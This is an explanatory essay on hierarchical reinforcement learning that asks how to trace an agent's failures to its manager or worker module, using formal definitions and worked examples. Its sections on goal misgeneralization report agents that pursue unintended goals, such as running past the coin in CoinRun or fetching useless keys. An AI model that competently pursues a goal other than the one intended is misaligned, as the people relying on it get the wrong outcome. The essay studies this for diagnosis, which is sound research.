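# Tracing subgoal errors to a module in hierarchical reinforcement learning agents

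## Hierarchical agents and why their errors might be traceable

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a family of methods for building agents that make decisions at more than one level. In the simplest arrangement, one part of the agent, the manager, picks an intermediate target, or subgoal, such as a doorway. Another part, the worker, picks the movements that lead there. When such an agent fails, the manager may have picked a bad subgoal, or the worker may have carried out a good one badly. Since the designers built the two parts separately, it seems possible to inspect them and find out which one caused the failure.

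### Terms from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment (its position in a maze, say) and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. A policy is the rule by which the agent acts: for each state, it gives a probability to each available action. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

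$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the agent's expected return if it starts there and follows its policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

Reward and value are easy to confuse, but the distinction is important. An agent that holds a key and is three moves from a chest worth 1 gets no reward in its present state. But if $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent walks straight to the chest, the state has a value of 0.81 because of the reward to come.

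### What the manager hands to the worker

*Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), mentions several reasons for splitting an agent into a manager and a worker, including better exploration, skills that carry over from one task to another, and making it easier to work out which decision in a long sequence led to the result. The designs differ in what crosses the module boundary, where the manager's output becomes the worker's input.

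In the oldest design considered here, each level passes commands to the level below. Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* divides a maze into quarters, divides each quarter again, and so on down to single cells, with a manager for each region at each level. A manager in the middle can command the sub-manager below it to go north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal inside the present region. The command becomes part of the state that the sub-manager uses to make its own choice. Commands initially have no meaning to the sub-manager, which learns to follow them because it is rewarded for obeying, even when a command was a mistake.

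Dayan and Hinton then moved the goal. The lower levels could still navigate the maze, but the system as a whole was slow to stop searching the old location. This failure can plausibly be traced to the choice of where to go, since the movement itself was sound.

In the second design, the manager chooses an option for the lower level to follow. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) defined an option in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* as a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$. The initiation set $I$ contains the states in which the option may start, $\pi$ is the policy the option follows, and $\beta$ gives the probability that it stops in each state. Their example is opening a door. The option may start only where there is a door, its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and it stops once the door is open. The manager is a policy over options. It picks one of the options available in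 the current state, and that option selects the actions until it stops and the manager picks again. An option can also time out if its stopping rule can depend on how long it has been running.

Two features of options matter when explaining a failure. First, an option for picking up an object and an option for putting it down may call for different actions in the same state, so a log of states and actions is incomplete unless it also records which option was running. Second, the manager can choose only from the options it has. Sutton and colleagues gave an agent in a four-room grid eight options, each ending in a hallway. Planning with those options alone could never completely solve the task when the goal was in the middle of a room. Klissarov and colleagues describe a pre-trained door-opening skill that encounters a stuck door, which needs a push and a jiggle. In that case, it is not obvious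 that either the manager or the skill made a mistake.

In the third design, the manager gives the worker a target state to reach. The worker is goal-conditioned, meaning its policy takes both the current state and the target as input. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduces an agent of this kind, HIRO, and tests it on a simulated four-legged "ant" that must, for instance, push a block aside to reach a location. Every $c$ steps the manager issues a vector $g_t$, a desired change in the position of the ant's body and limbs. The target is $s_t + g_t$, and a fixed formula updates the vector on the steps in between so that the target stays fixed while the ant moves. The worker's reward is the negative of its distance from the target. This design is the most convenient for diagnosis, at least in principle, because the target and the state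 the ant reached are in the same coordinates, so an observer can subtract one from the other.

### Goal and capability misgeneralization

Researchers who study single-network agents made a similar distinction between pursuing the wrong goal and pursuing a goal badly, though these agents have no separate modules to which the errors could be traced. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied agents that do well in training but earn little reward in a changed environment. In capability misgeneralization, which they call capability generalization failure, the agent loses its competence and does nothing sensible. In goal misgeneralization, the agent stays competent but pursues something other than the intended goal.

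Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The player starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. When as few as 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more reliably.

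The agent's behaviour fit two possible goals, "move right" and "go to the wall", so Langosco and colleagues tested it with a wall it could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates value during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Inferring the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have given the wrong answer about what the agent does.

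Langosco and colleagues also formalized the distinction by comparing two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of states and actions in a run. The first is that an agent is pursuing one of a list of possible goals, which gives the trajectory probability $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)$, averaged over those goals. The second is that a device is following a fixed rule from observations to actions, which gives it probability $p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$. If reward is low and $p_{\mathrm{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\mathrm{dev}}$, the policy counts as goal misgeneralization. The test worked well on scripted walks through a small grid. It gave a walker that headed efficiently for the goal's old position a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, and gave 0.07 to one that wandered at random once off its memorised path.

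The calculation quickly becomes intractable outside such grids, and Langosco and colleagues concede that it is hard to choose a useful prior over goals. Hierarchical agents pose a further problem because the test scores the trajectory as a whole. A manager and worker that move efficiently to the wrong doorway get the same score as a single network that does the same.

Later work suggests that goal misgeneralization is predictable and can be reduced. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to seek objects of particular shapes and colours, then tested them on 276 pairs of objects, most of them unlike anything in training. They gave each object one score per agent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often, although nothing in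 the training had required the agents to be so consistent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to make the problem rarer by changing how training situations are chosen.

Goal misgeneralization corresponds only roughly to errors by the manager, and capability misgeneralization to errors by the worker. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar division for agents that set their own targets, between the validity of the targets and competence in reaching them. But it also points out that to judge a target, an agent has to understand whether and how it can get there, and that this understanding is itself a capability. A manager that sends its worker to an unreachable doorway may therefore have the right goal but a poor idea of what the worker can do.

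### Wanting a key or misjudging it

Intermediate goals make the diagnosis harder still, because an agent may pursue one it does not need. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that moved through a grid one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. With the door removed and the key left in place, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. In another layout, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without a key (71% against 76%).

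Two explanations predict the detour. The model may have learned something like a preference for keys themselves, and would collect one whatever the result. Or it may value only reaching the goal square but plan badly, because keys usually help and it has not learned that this one doesn't. Langosco and colleagues describe a maze agent that collects more keys than it has chests to open, which could be explained in the same two ways. Arghal and colleagues warn that limited capability can distort any purely behavioural test of an agent's goals.

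The underlying distinction is between means and ends. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, illustrate it with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, and an assistant cooking for her needs to know which. In reinforcement learning terms, vegetables give Alice reward if she likes them, but if she eats them only for her health, they have value without being rewarding themselves.

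The mistake can greatly reduce the reward an agent receives. Marklund and colleagues describe a world of three states. The common state gives a reward of 0 and takes a long time to leave. The intermediate state gives −1 per step, and the final state gives a large reward $M$ before the agent returns to the common state. Suppose a faulty reward function assigns $M/20$ to the intermediate state. If $M is large enough and the common state slow enough to leave, the best policy under that function is to stay in the intermediate state forever, at a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average. The example shows that a little misplaced reward on a means can be enough to ruin the outcome, but the paper concerns reward functions learned from people's choices, so it does not show that trained agents make this mistake on their own.

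Watching the agent for longer would not settle the matter by itself. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$ that turns reward functions into policies, so that $p(R) = \pi$. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner simply outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Less contrived pairs can also match the same behaviour. An agent that likes keys and plans well behaves exactly like one that hates keys and chooses the actions that minimise its reward. Preferring simple explanations does not help either, because some of the degenerate pairs are among the simplest.

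Armstrong and Mindermann had human preferences in mind, but their theorem holds for any policy. Inferring a goal from a policy therefore requires an assumption about the planner. The permeable wall in CoinRun could distinguish between two candidate goals because it was reasonable to assume that the agent could stop at a wall if the wall was its goal. A similar assumption is harder to make with a useless key, because the quality of the agent's planning is in doubt.

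### What separate modules might add

The theorem applies when the policy is the only evidence, but in a hierarchical agent an observer can also record the subgoal that the manager emits. If the manager set the key as the subgoal and the worker fetched it, the detour began with the manager. If the manager set the exit as the subgoal and the worker went to the key anyway, the worker is the likely source of the error.

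Some evidence suggests that knowing about the hierarchy helps. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) tries to infer what a planner values from its behaviour. In a toy model, the standard method failed when the planner worked hierarchically, while a method that accounted for the hierarchy stayed accurate. The hierarchy-aware method was also much better at predicting the goals of people playing Wikispeedia, a game of navigating between Wikipedia articles. Klissarov and colleagues expect similar benefits for people who supervise agents. A person can understand and correct a subgoal such as "reach the stairs", but would find a robot's joint forces nearly impossible to interpret. Dividing a task into segments also makes it easier to see which one went unfinished and to look for the error there.

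Some developers already sort failures by module. *SCOPE* (2025) describes an agent for text-based crafting tasks with a manager that proposes subgoals and an "employee" that carries them out. Typical employee failures include trying to craft an item without the ingredients and issuing commands that the game does not support. These errors are hard to attribute to the employee alone, because most occur when it starts from an unfamiliar inventory, which depends partly on earlier subgoals. The manager also learns through further training to avoid subgoals that this particular employee tends to fail, so a subgoal that looks too cautious may be a sensible choice given the employee's weaknesses. A version without a manager to adjust the plan succeeded only 24% of the time.

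The first question is whether one can trace a given failure to a single module. The failure is a subgoal error if the manager could have chosen a better subgoal, and an execution error if the worker failed at a subgoal within its reach or reached it inefficiently. Tracing a failure to the manager would still not show why the manager chose that subgoal. The manager is a policy that maps states to subgoals, and one that repeatedly sends the worker for keys may have keys as its goal or may misestimate how useful they are.

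The other question is whether findings from hierarchical agents hold for monolithic networks, which map observations to actions without a designed division between choosing a subgoal and pursuing it. Klissarov and colleagues allow that such a network may encode a hierarchy implicitly in its parameters. The CoinRun agent and the language model that went after the useless key are both monolithic networks. If either has anything like a manager, no one designed it, so no one knows in advance where its output would be.

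## Deciding what counts as each module's error

Whether a manager chose a bad subgoal depends on what else it could have chosen and which worker would have carried out the choice. Two people who agree on everything that happened in a run can still blame different modules if they compare the run with different alternatives.

### Two routes and two verdicts

Suppose the manager can send the worker to the goal by route A or route B. Route A is short but hard to navigate. An ideal worker would need 4 steps, while the actual worker needs 20. Route B is a plain corridor that takes either worker 9 steps.

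If the manager picks A, the run takes 20 steps. An ideal worker would take 4 steps on A and 9 on B, so by the ideal-worker standard the manager chose correctly and the worker wasted 16 steps. The actual worker would take only 9 steps on B, so by the actual-worker standard the manager chose wrongly and wasted 11 steps. If the manager picks B instead, the run takes 9 steps. This is the best the actual worker can do, so the manager chose correctly by the actual-worker standard. By the ideal-worker standard it wasted 5 steps, because an ideal worker would have finished in 4 on A.

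The best possible run takes 4 steps, and each standard divides the steps beyond those 4 differently. The ideal-worker standard attributes to the manager only the extra steps an ideal worker would take on the chosen route, and attributes the rest to the actual worker. The actual-worker standard attributes to the manager the extra steps this worker takes on the chosen route compared with its own best route. The remaining 5 steps (9 − 4) are due to the worker, which needs at least 9 steps whichever route the manager picks.

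| Manager's choice | Steps taken | Steps over the best possible | Ideal-worker standard | Actual-worker standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 20 | 16 | manager 0, worker 16 | manager 11, worker 5 |
| Route B | 9 | 5 | manager 5, worker 0 | manager 0, worker 5 |

Mixing the standards gives nonsensical totals. Judging the manager by the actual worker (11 steps wasted) and the worker by an ideal one (16 steps wasted) assigns 27 steps of blame for a run that was only 16 steps too long. The 5 steps attributed to the worker on route B are also odd, since it walked the corridor perfectly. They reflect how badly it would have done on route A, which it never took.

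The right standard depends on what the engineer can change. An engineer who can't change the worker needs to know whether the manager chose the best subgoals for it, and so should evaluate the manager with the actual worker. An engineer deciding whether to build a better worker should also evaluate the manager with an ideal one.

Training often pushes managers towards the actual-worker standard. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a manager's subgoals may be impossible for its worker, and that HIRO therefore relabels past subgoals to match what the worker did. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) retrains a robot's planner on subgoals from successful runs, which its controller can reach. Managers that have adapted to a weak worker will tend to pick route B, which lowers their score under the ideal-worker standard.

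### Subgoal errors, execution errors and wrong stopping

To define the errors exactly, let $Q_w(s, g)$ be the expected return if the manager sets subgoal $g$ in state $s$, worker $w$ pursues it, and the agent then carries on in some stated way. The manager makes a subgoal error if another subgoal would have had a higher expected return. The size of the error is

$$\max_{g'} Q_w(s, g') - Q_w(s, g),$$

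where the maximum runs over the subgoals the manager could have issued.

To apply the formula, the person making the diagnosis has to specify three things. The first is the worker, as in the two-route example. The second is the set of available subgoals, because a manager that can only select hallways makes no subgoal error by failing to select the middle of a room. The third is which choices will follow the subgoal. Fetching a key is a good subgoal if the agent will then open the chest, but it wastes time if the manager will never send it to the chest. Someone who assumes ideal later choices will place the error at the chest, while someone who assumes the manager's own later choices will place it at the key.

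An execution error occurs when the worker fails to reach a feasible subgoal or reaches it wastefully. Its size is the expected reward that a reference worker would collect while pursuing the subgoal, minus what the actual worker would collect. Feasibility also has to be defined relative to a particular worker, and this has to be a reference worker that is at least somewhat competent. If it were the actual worker, a worker that can't do anything would have no feasible subgoals, so it would never make an execution error and every failure would count as the manager's error.

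Both definitions use expected values, so in a stochastic environment a single failed run is weak evidence of a module's error. On a slippery floor, for example, a good worker will sometimes miss an easy subgoal.

Wrong stopping means that the agent abandons a subgoal it should have kept pursuing, or keeps pursuing one it should have abandoned. It needs its own category because agents differ in what controls stopping. An option includes a stopping rule along with its low-level policy. HIRO's manager issues a new subgoal every $c$ steps, and its designers chose the value of $c$. In other systems, the programmer specifies the conditions that end each subtask, so neither module controls when to stop.

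### Splitting the value between a subtask and what follows

Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, gives a way to calculate how much of an agent's expected return comes from each subtask. MAXQ organises a task as a set of subroutines that call one another. The value of calling subtask $a$ from within a parent task $i$ is a sum of two terms:

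$$Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a).$$

$V(a, s)$ is the expected reward while the subtask runs. $C(i, s, a)$, the completion function, is the expected reward from the end of the subtask to the end of the parent task, discounted to the start of the subtask.

In Dietterich's example, a taxi in a grid of 25 squares has to fetch a passenger and deliver them to a destination. It earns −1 for each action and +20 for the delivery. The top-level task, Root, can call Get (fetch the passenger) or Put (deliver them), and both call Navigate. In the state Dietterich works through, the taxi is one square from the passenger. Get takes one move and one pickup, so its value is −2. Delivery then takes seven moves and one putdown, so the completion value is 20 − 8 = 12. The value of the state is −2 + 12 = 10.

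The same split applies one level down. The −2 for Get consists of −1 for navigating to the passenger and −1 for completing Get with a pickup. So Get is Root's worker and Navigate's manager, and the definitions above apply separately at each boundary.

This decomposition seems well suited to diagnosis. Suppose the taxi wanders and Get takes six actions instead of two. Its value drops from −2 to −6, the completion value stays at 12, and the whole loss of 4 appears in the worker's term. The completion value doesn't change because Get always ends the same way, with the taxi at the passenger's location and the passenger on board. Dietterich calls subtasks like this "funnel" actions. The rest of the trip has the same value whatever route the taxi took, at least if the agent doesn't discount later rewards. With discounting, a slow pickup also makes the +20 worth less, so some of the loss caused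 by the worker appears in the completion term.

The split can also assign an error to the wrong module. Dietterich adds a fuel tank, a filling station, and a penalty of −20 for running out of fuel to the taxi task. The penalty counts towards Navigate's value because Navigate is running when the fuel runs out, but Navigate has no action that could add fuel. Root should have sent the taxi to the filling station earlier, so a reader who goes by the value terms alone will attribute Root's mistake to Navigate.

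Dietterich proposes that the programmer divide the reward by hand, so that the navigation actions receive their −1 each and Root receives the fuel penalty. He expected this to be easy in most domains and left automating it as an open problem. A diagnosis based on these divided rewards therefore depends on the programmer's earlier judgment about which module is responsible for each part of the reward.

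### When every module is optimal and the whole is not

Subtasks that can end in more than one place cause a deeper problem. Dietterich distinguishes two kinds of optimality for hierarchical agents. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it has the highest return of any policy the hierarchy allows. It is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks it calls.

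The two can differ even in a tiny maze. A robot starts in the left room, which has an upper and a lower door, and has to reach a goal in the right room. Each move carries a penalty of 1. The programmer defines two subtasks. Exit ends when the robot leaves the left room by either door, and GotoGoal ends when it reaches the goal. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower door.

Suppose the robot is 3 moves from the upper door and 2 from the lower one. The best policy for Exit uses the lower door because it is closer. GotoGoal then follows the shortest path to the goal, which takes 6 more moves, for a total of 8. Leaving by the upper door would have taken 5 moves, 3 to the door and 2 to the goal.

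The Exit subtask left the room as fast as possible, and GotoGoal went straight to the goal. In each room, the manager called the only available subtask that made sense. By the definitions above, there was no subgoal error and no execution error, yet the robot wasted 3 moves. The fault is in how the programmer specified Exit. If the manager had been able to choose which door to use, the same trip would have contained an ordinary subgoal error.

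Pseudo-rewards can fix the problem in the maze. MAXQ lets the programmer assign one to each place where a subtask can end, to indicate during training how desirable that ending is. In the maze, both doors had a pseudo-reward of 0. With −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower, the best policy for Exit is also the best for the whole trip. But the programmer has to know or guess those values, and a bad guess can greatly reduce the agent's reward. Dietterich describes a variant with a large penalty $L$ next to the upper door, where the programmer still forces the robot out that way by giving the lower door a pseudo-reward of $-10L$. The recursively optimal policy then incurs the penalty, and increasing $L$ can make it arbitrarily worse than the hierarchically optimal policy.

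The opposite mistake is to find an error where there isn't one. In another of Dietterich's examples, an agent has to buy milk and film. The best plan is to buy the milk at a more distant store, because that store also sells film. Anyone who judged the milk subtask on its own would record an execution error because the agent skipped a closer store, even though its behavior was best for the whole task.

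Designers often accept recursive optimality anyway, because it lets an agent learn each subtask without knowing why the parent called it, and reuse it elsewhere. *Policy-contingent abstraction for robust robot control* (2012) explains that hierarchical optimality requires keeping track of all the situations in which a parent might call a subtask. This is essential when the subtask has several goal states, but the agent can then ignore less of the state, and the method scales worse. So before calling a worker's behaviour an error, it helps to check what the worker was trained to do, since training it only to leave the room does not teach it to prefer the upper door.

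### Stopping at the wrong time

Bad stopping conditions can cause endless loops as well as detours. Dietterich considers a version of the maze in which the robot can also move west, and the right-hand room's subtask ends successfully when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. This definition is natural because it resembles the one for the left room. But unless the robot is already near the goal, its quickest way to finish the subtask is to go back out through a door. It then has to leave the left room again, so it goes back and forth forever, even though its policy for each subtask is again optimal. Dietterich found such bugs easy to create and warns that they can be hard to avoid in more complex domains.

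An agent can also stop pursuing a subgoal too late. In a version of the taxi task, the passenger changes their destination with probability 0.3 just after the taxi sets off with them. The original destination was the right subgoal when the agent chose it, and the taxi drives there competently, but the agent is wrong to keep going after the passenger changes their mind. Dietterich found that the best policy that always finishes its subtasks was slow to respond to the change, while an agent that reconsidered at every step reached optimal performance.

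Sutton and colleagues, in the paper that defined options, give a rule for detecting this kind of error. At each step, the agent compares the value of continuing the current option, $Q(s, o)$, with the value of choosing afresh, $V(s)$, and switches if continuing is worth less. They prove that an agent that follows this rule never does worse than one that always waits for its options to finish. *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions* (Sutton, Singh and colleagues, 1998) had already presented a theorem on the gains from switching flexibly between given controllers. The difference $V(s) - Q(s, o)$ is a reasonable measure of how wrong it is to continue the option.

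However, the rule requires accurate values in the middle of a subtask, which an agent is least likely to have. A taxi that always finishes its subtasks mostly tries putting the passenger down at the four special locations where trips begin and end, so it learns little about what would happen elsewhere. Dietterich warns that abruptly switching such an agent to reconsidering its subtask at every step gives quite bad results. In the experiments, the agent was initially committed to a subtask for up to 500 actions, and the limit fell by 10 with each trial until it reached 1. Performance dipped during the change and then recovered. A diagnosis that relies on values learned under full commitment could report stopping errors that aren't there.

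Whether a choice counts as an error also depends on the agent's training objective. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a "deliberation cost", a penalty that designers add for ending options too often, so that the agent learns distinct skills that last. An agent trained with this penalty may be right, under that objective, to persist with an option that is slightly worse than the alternative.

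Until recently, researchers commonly grouped losses from stopping with losses from bad policies. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) distinguishes between the loss that committing to a subtask causes while the agent is running and the loss it causes by affecting what the agent learns. In experiments with option-based and goal-conditioned agents, changing how the agent executed its subtasks and changing what it learned from gave complementary gains. This suggests that fixing a trained agent's stopping rule will recover only part of the loss from commitment, because some of the damage is already in the policies.

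### Subgoals that the worker cannot reach

So far the worker could reach every subgoal, if sometimes slowly. Managers that generate their own targets with a learned model can also ask for the impossible. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, study this problem and define feasibility precisely. Let $D_\pi(s, g)$ be the first time step at which an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ reaches target $g$. The feasibility of the target within $\tau$ steps is the probability

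$$p(D_\pi(s, g) \le \tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} p(D_\pi(s, g) = t),$$

and the target counts as $\tau$-feasible if this probability is greater than zero.

Feasibility therefore depends on the state, the policy and the time limit as well as the target. With a limit of 10 steps, route A is feasible for the ideal worker but not for the actual one. Requiring only a probability greater than zero is also very lenient, since a target that the worker reaches once in a million attempts would count as feasible. A diagnosis needs a stricter, explicitly stated threshold.

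An infeasible target does harm by leading the manager to overestimate the value of pursuing it. Zhao and colleagues write this value as the reward along the way plus the discounted value of the state where the agent stops, either because it arrived or because time ran out. This has the same form as Dietterich's sum of subtask value and completion value. A manager that assumes the worker will arrive uses the value of the target instead of the value of the state where the worker will actually stop, so a high-value but unreachable target looks like the best choice.

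Zhao and colleagues sort single-state targets into three classes:

- Reachable targets are those that some policy could reach from the current state, given unlimited time.
- Never reachable targets are "states" that don't exist in the environment at all.
- Currently unreachable targets are real states that the agent cannot get to from where it is now, though it might have from somewhere else.

A target counts as reachable if some policy could reach it, however long that takes. The actual worker may still have no realistic chance of reaching it before the deadline.

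SwordShieldMonster, a small grid world, was built to provide examples of all three. The agent has to cross a field of lava traps, find a sword and a shield, and then defeat a monster. Touching lava ends the episode, and so does approaching the monster without both items. The agent can't drop an item after picking it up. A picture of the grid with no agent in it is never reachable. A state in which the agent has no sword is reachable at the start, but becomes unreachable as soon as the agent picks up the sword. The manager can easily make this second mistake, because the target looks normal and was sensible a few moments earlier.

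A target can also be a set of states, such as "outside the left room". Zhao and colleagues prove that removing the unreachable states from such a set doesn't change its feasibility, so a target is infeasible only if every state in it is unreachable. For example, blocking one door may make "leave by the upper door" infeasible, but "leave the room" remains feasible if another door is open.

The remedy is an evaluator, an extra network that estimates how many steps the agent will need to reach a proposed target. It learns from a recursion in which the number of steps from the current state is one more than the number from the next state. The number from the next state is zero if that state satisfies the target, and infinite if the episode has ended without reaching it. The evaluator outputs a probability for each number of steps, so the same network works for different time limits.

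The difficult part is finding suitable training data. These agents usually learn about targets by hindsight, treating a state they happened to reach as if it had been the target all along, so most of their training targets are reachable. Zhao and colleagues therefore added targets proposed by the agent's own generator, many of which may not exist, and states from other episodes of the same task, which may be unreachable in the current one. In their main mixture, half of the examples came from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes and a quarter from the generator.

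The evaluator was tested on several planning agents, including Skipper, which plans over a graph of proposed states and chooses one as its next target. Skipper trained on 50 grids and was then tested on new ones, some with more lava and some with less. About 3% of the targets it generated were never reachable, and about 5% were currently unreachable. Across 20 independent training runs, adding the evaluator made Skipper's feasibility estimates much more accurate, reduced how often it chose infeasible targets, and improved its performance on the new grids.

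Even a small percentage of bad targets can matter a great deal, because a planner searches for the target that looks best, and that may be an impossible one. Bad targets matter even more for LEAP, another of the agents tested, because it plans a single chain of subgoals and one impossible subgoal spoils the whole chain. LEAP failed so often on the full-sized grids that Zhao and colleagues had to use smaller ones to get results they could analyse. The evaluator also helped LEAP on these smaller grids.

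These results suggest that infeasible subgoals caused a real share of the failures, but they don't measure that share. The additional training data also improved the agents' estimates for reachable targets. In the LEAP experiment, the mixture that performed best was also the most efficient for learning about reachable targets, and Zhao and colleagues think this is the likely reason for its success. Some of the gain may therefore have come from choosing better among reachable targets.

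Other researchers have found the same problem in different settings. In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a manager that learns to choose safe subgoals may pick one that is safe in itself but lies behind an obstacle, so the worker would have to find a long way round. *Receding-Horizon Pushing with Composable Object-Centric Policies* (2026) observes that planners which check feasibility mostly use the check to reject or rank candidates. It describes a robot that also feeds the worker's failures back to the planner, so the planner's costs come to reflect what the worker can do. Hierarchical Actor-Critic, a training method, does something similar by testing subgoals on the current worker.

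### Why feasibility cuts across goal and capability

In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao associates goal generalization with whether an agent's targets are valid and capability generalization with how well it reaches them, but adds that the research did not start from this view. According to Zhao, generating fewer hallucinated targets would directly reduce goal misgeneralization, while better feasibility estimates reduce failures of both goal and capability generalization.

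The mapping is difficult to apply to particular cases. It is appealing because it seems to match the module boundary, assigning targets to the manager and competence to the worker.

If an agent already has the sword and sets out for a state in which it doesn't, the mapping classifies the error as goal misgeneralization because the target is invalid. But the agent may still be pursuing the monster, as its designers intended, and may merely have failed to learn that it can't put the sword down. Its behavior also doesn't look like competent pursuit of the wrong goal. Because the target is impossible to reach, an observer who saw only the agent's movements would probably conclude that it had lost its competence.

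Route A with a 10-step limit is a bigger problem for the mapping. The target is infeasible for the present worker, so the manager's choice counts as invalid. If engineers train the worker to complete the route in 4 steps, the target becomes valid, although the manager and its objective have not changed. A classification of the manager's goals should not depend on another module's ability.

A manager can also be too pessimistic. Zhao and colleagues point out that an agent that wrongly believes a reachable target is infeasible may turn to a riskier alternative. In that case, the manager passes over a valid, better target because it misjudges what the worker can do.

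A target can also be feasible but wrong. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin easily reached the end of the level. A feasibility evaluator would have approved that target every time, because it estimates only whether the agent can reach a target, not whether anyone wants it to.

"Valid" thus covers two separate properties: whether a specified worker could reach the target in time, and whether reaching it would have served the intended goal. The mapping works best when any reasonable choice of reference worker could have reached the target. Failure to reach it then reflects on the worker's competence, and a harmful target reflects on the manager's choice.

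## Checking that the boundary between manager and worker carries a subgoal

The definitions of subgoal error and execution error assume that the manager's output specifies what the worker should bring about. Separating the agent into two modules does not guarantee this. Suppose a manager can send one of two signals, which the designers label "left door" and "right door". After training, the worker may leave by the nearer door whichever signal it receives, or it may respond in an unintended way, such as walking quickly after one signal and slowly after the other. In either case, the log may show the signal "left door" followed by an exit through the right door. A reader would classify this as an execution error, even though the worker never learned to associate the signals with doors.

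Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, measured how far a division in a network's wiring produces a division of labour. Their network had two halves of 100 neurons, each of which saw a different handwritten digit. The task was to name one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. Each half could specialise in its own digit, because it only needed to pass on whether that digit was odd or even. They varied the number of connections between the halves, from one in each direction to all 10,000, and measured specialisation in three ways. Two of the measures began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections were present. The third rose sooner, but only slightly until fewer than about 11% were present. A network's wiring can therefore look clearly modular while both halves work on both digits.

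A later version of the work, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), adds that specialization appears only when the environment's features are meaningfully separable, and that it varies over time depending on when and how much the modules communicate.

These were toy networks, and neither half gave the other instructions. A manager usually sends its worker only a short vector or the name of an option, and such a narrow channel should favour specialization. But it only limits how much the manager can communicate. The signal's meaning depends on how the designers train the two modules.

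### Rewarding the worker for obedience

In Dayan and Hinton's feudal system, sub-managers earn reward only by obeying their managers, a rule called reward hiding. If a sub-manager ignores an order to go south, goes east and happens to find the goal, it gets no reward. Under a second rule, information hiding, the sub-manager does not know what task its manager is working on, so it cannot pursue that task directly. Dayan and Hinton concede that a sub-manager could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager if it knew the larger task.

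The manager should not learn from commands that were not followed. After each move, a level of the hierarchy updates its value estimates only if every level below carried out its command. In the example above, the manager therefore does not learn that commanding a move south leads to the goal. The rule applies to each transition separately, so one disobeyed command does not disqualify the rest of the episode. The rule slows early learning because the higher levels have little to learn from until the lower levels start to obey. In the maze, the system first learned from the bottom up and was initially slower than an ordinary learner without a hierarchy.

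An agent trained this way is convenient to diagnose because the worker has no competing incentive. If it misses a subgoal, either it lacked the ability or the command was impossible. However, the manager doesn't learn how often its commands fail, because the transitions that would show this are discarded. Dayan and Hinton needed a time-out for impossible commands, such as a command to search for the goal in the wrong region.

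*Strict Subgoal Execution* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rule, but penalises the manager for a missed subgoal instead of discarding the experience. The manager picks a target location, a planner finds a path of waypoints to it, and the worker follows the path. If the worker ends up close enough to the target, the manager receives all the reward collected on the way and the episode continues. If not, the manager receives zero reward and the episode ends, so it also loses any reward it could have earned later. When the worker gets only part of the way, the system stores another record with the last waypoint reached in place of the original target.

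The hardest test was a maze in which a simulated ant had to collect two keys before going to the goal. The full system learned to do this with three subgoals. Hwang and colleagues also tried the more usual hindsight method, which treats places the ant happened to reach as if the manager had chosen them as subgoals. Neither that version nor one that stored experience in the ordinary way ever learned the task. They argue that hindsight hides the failure from the manager, so it keeps choosing subgoals that don't work.

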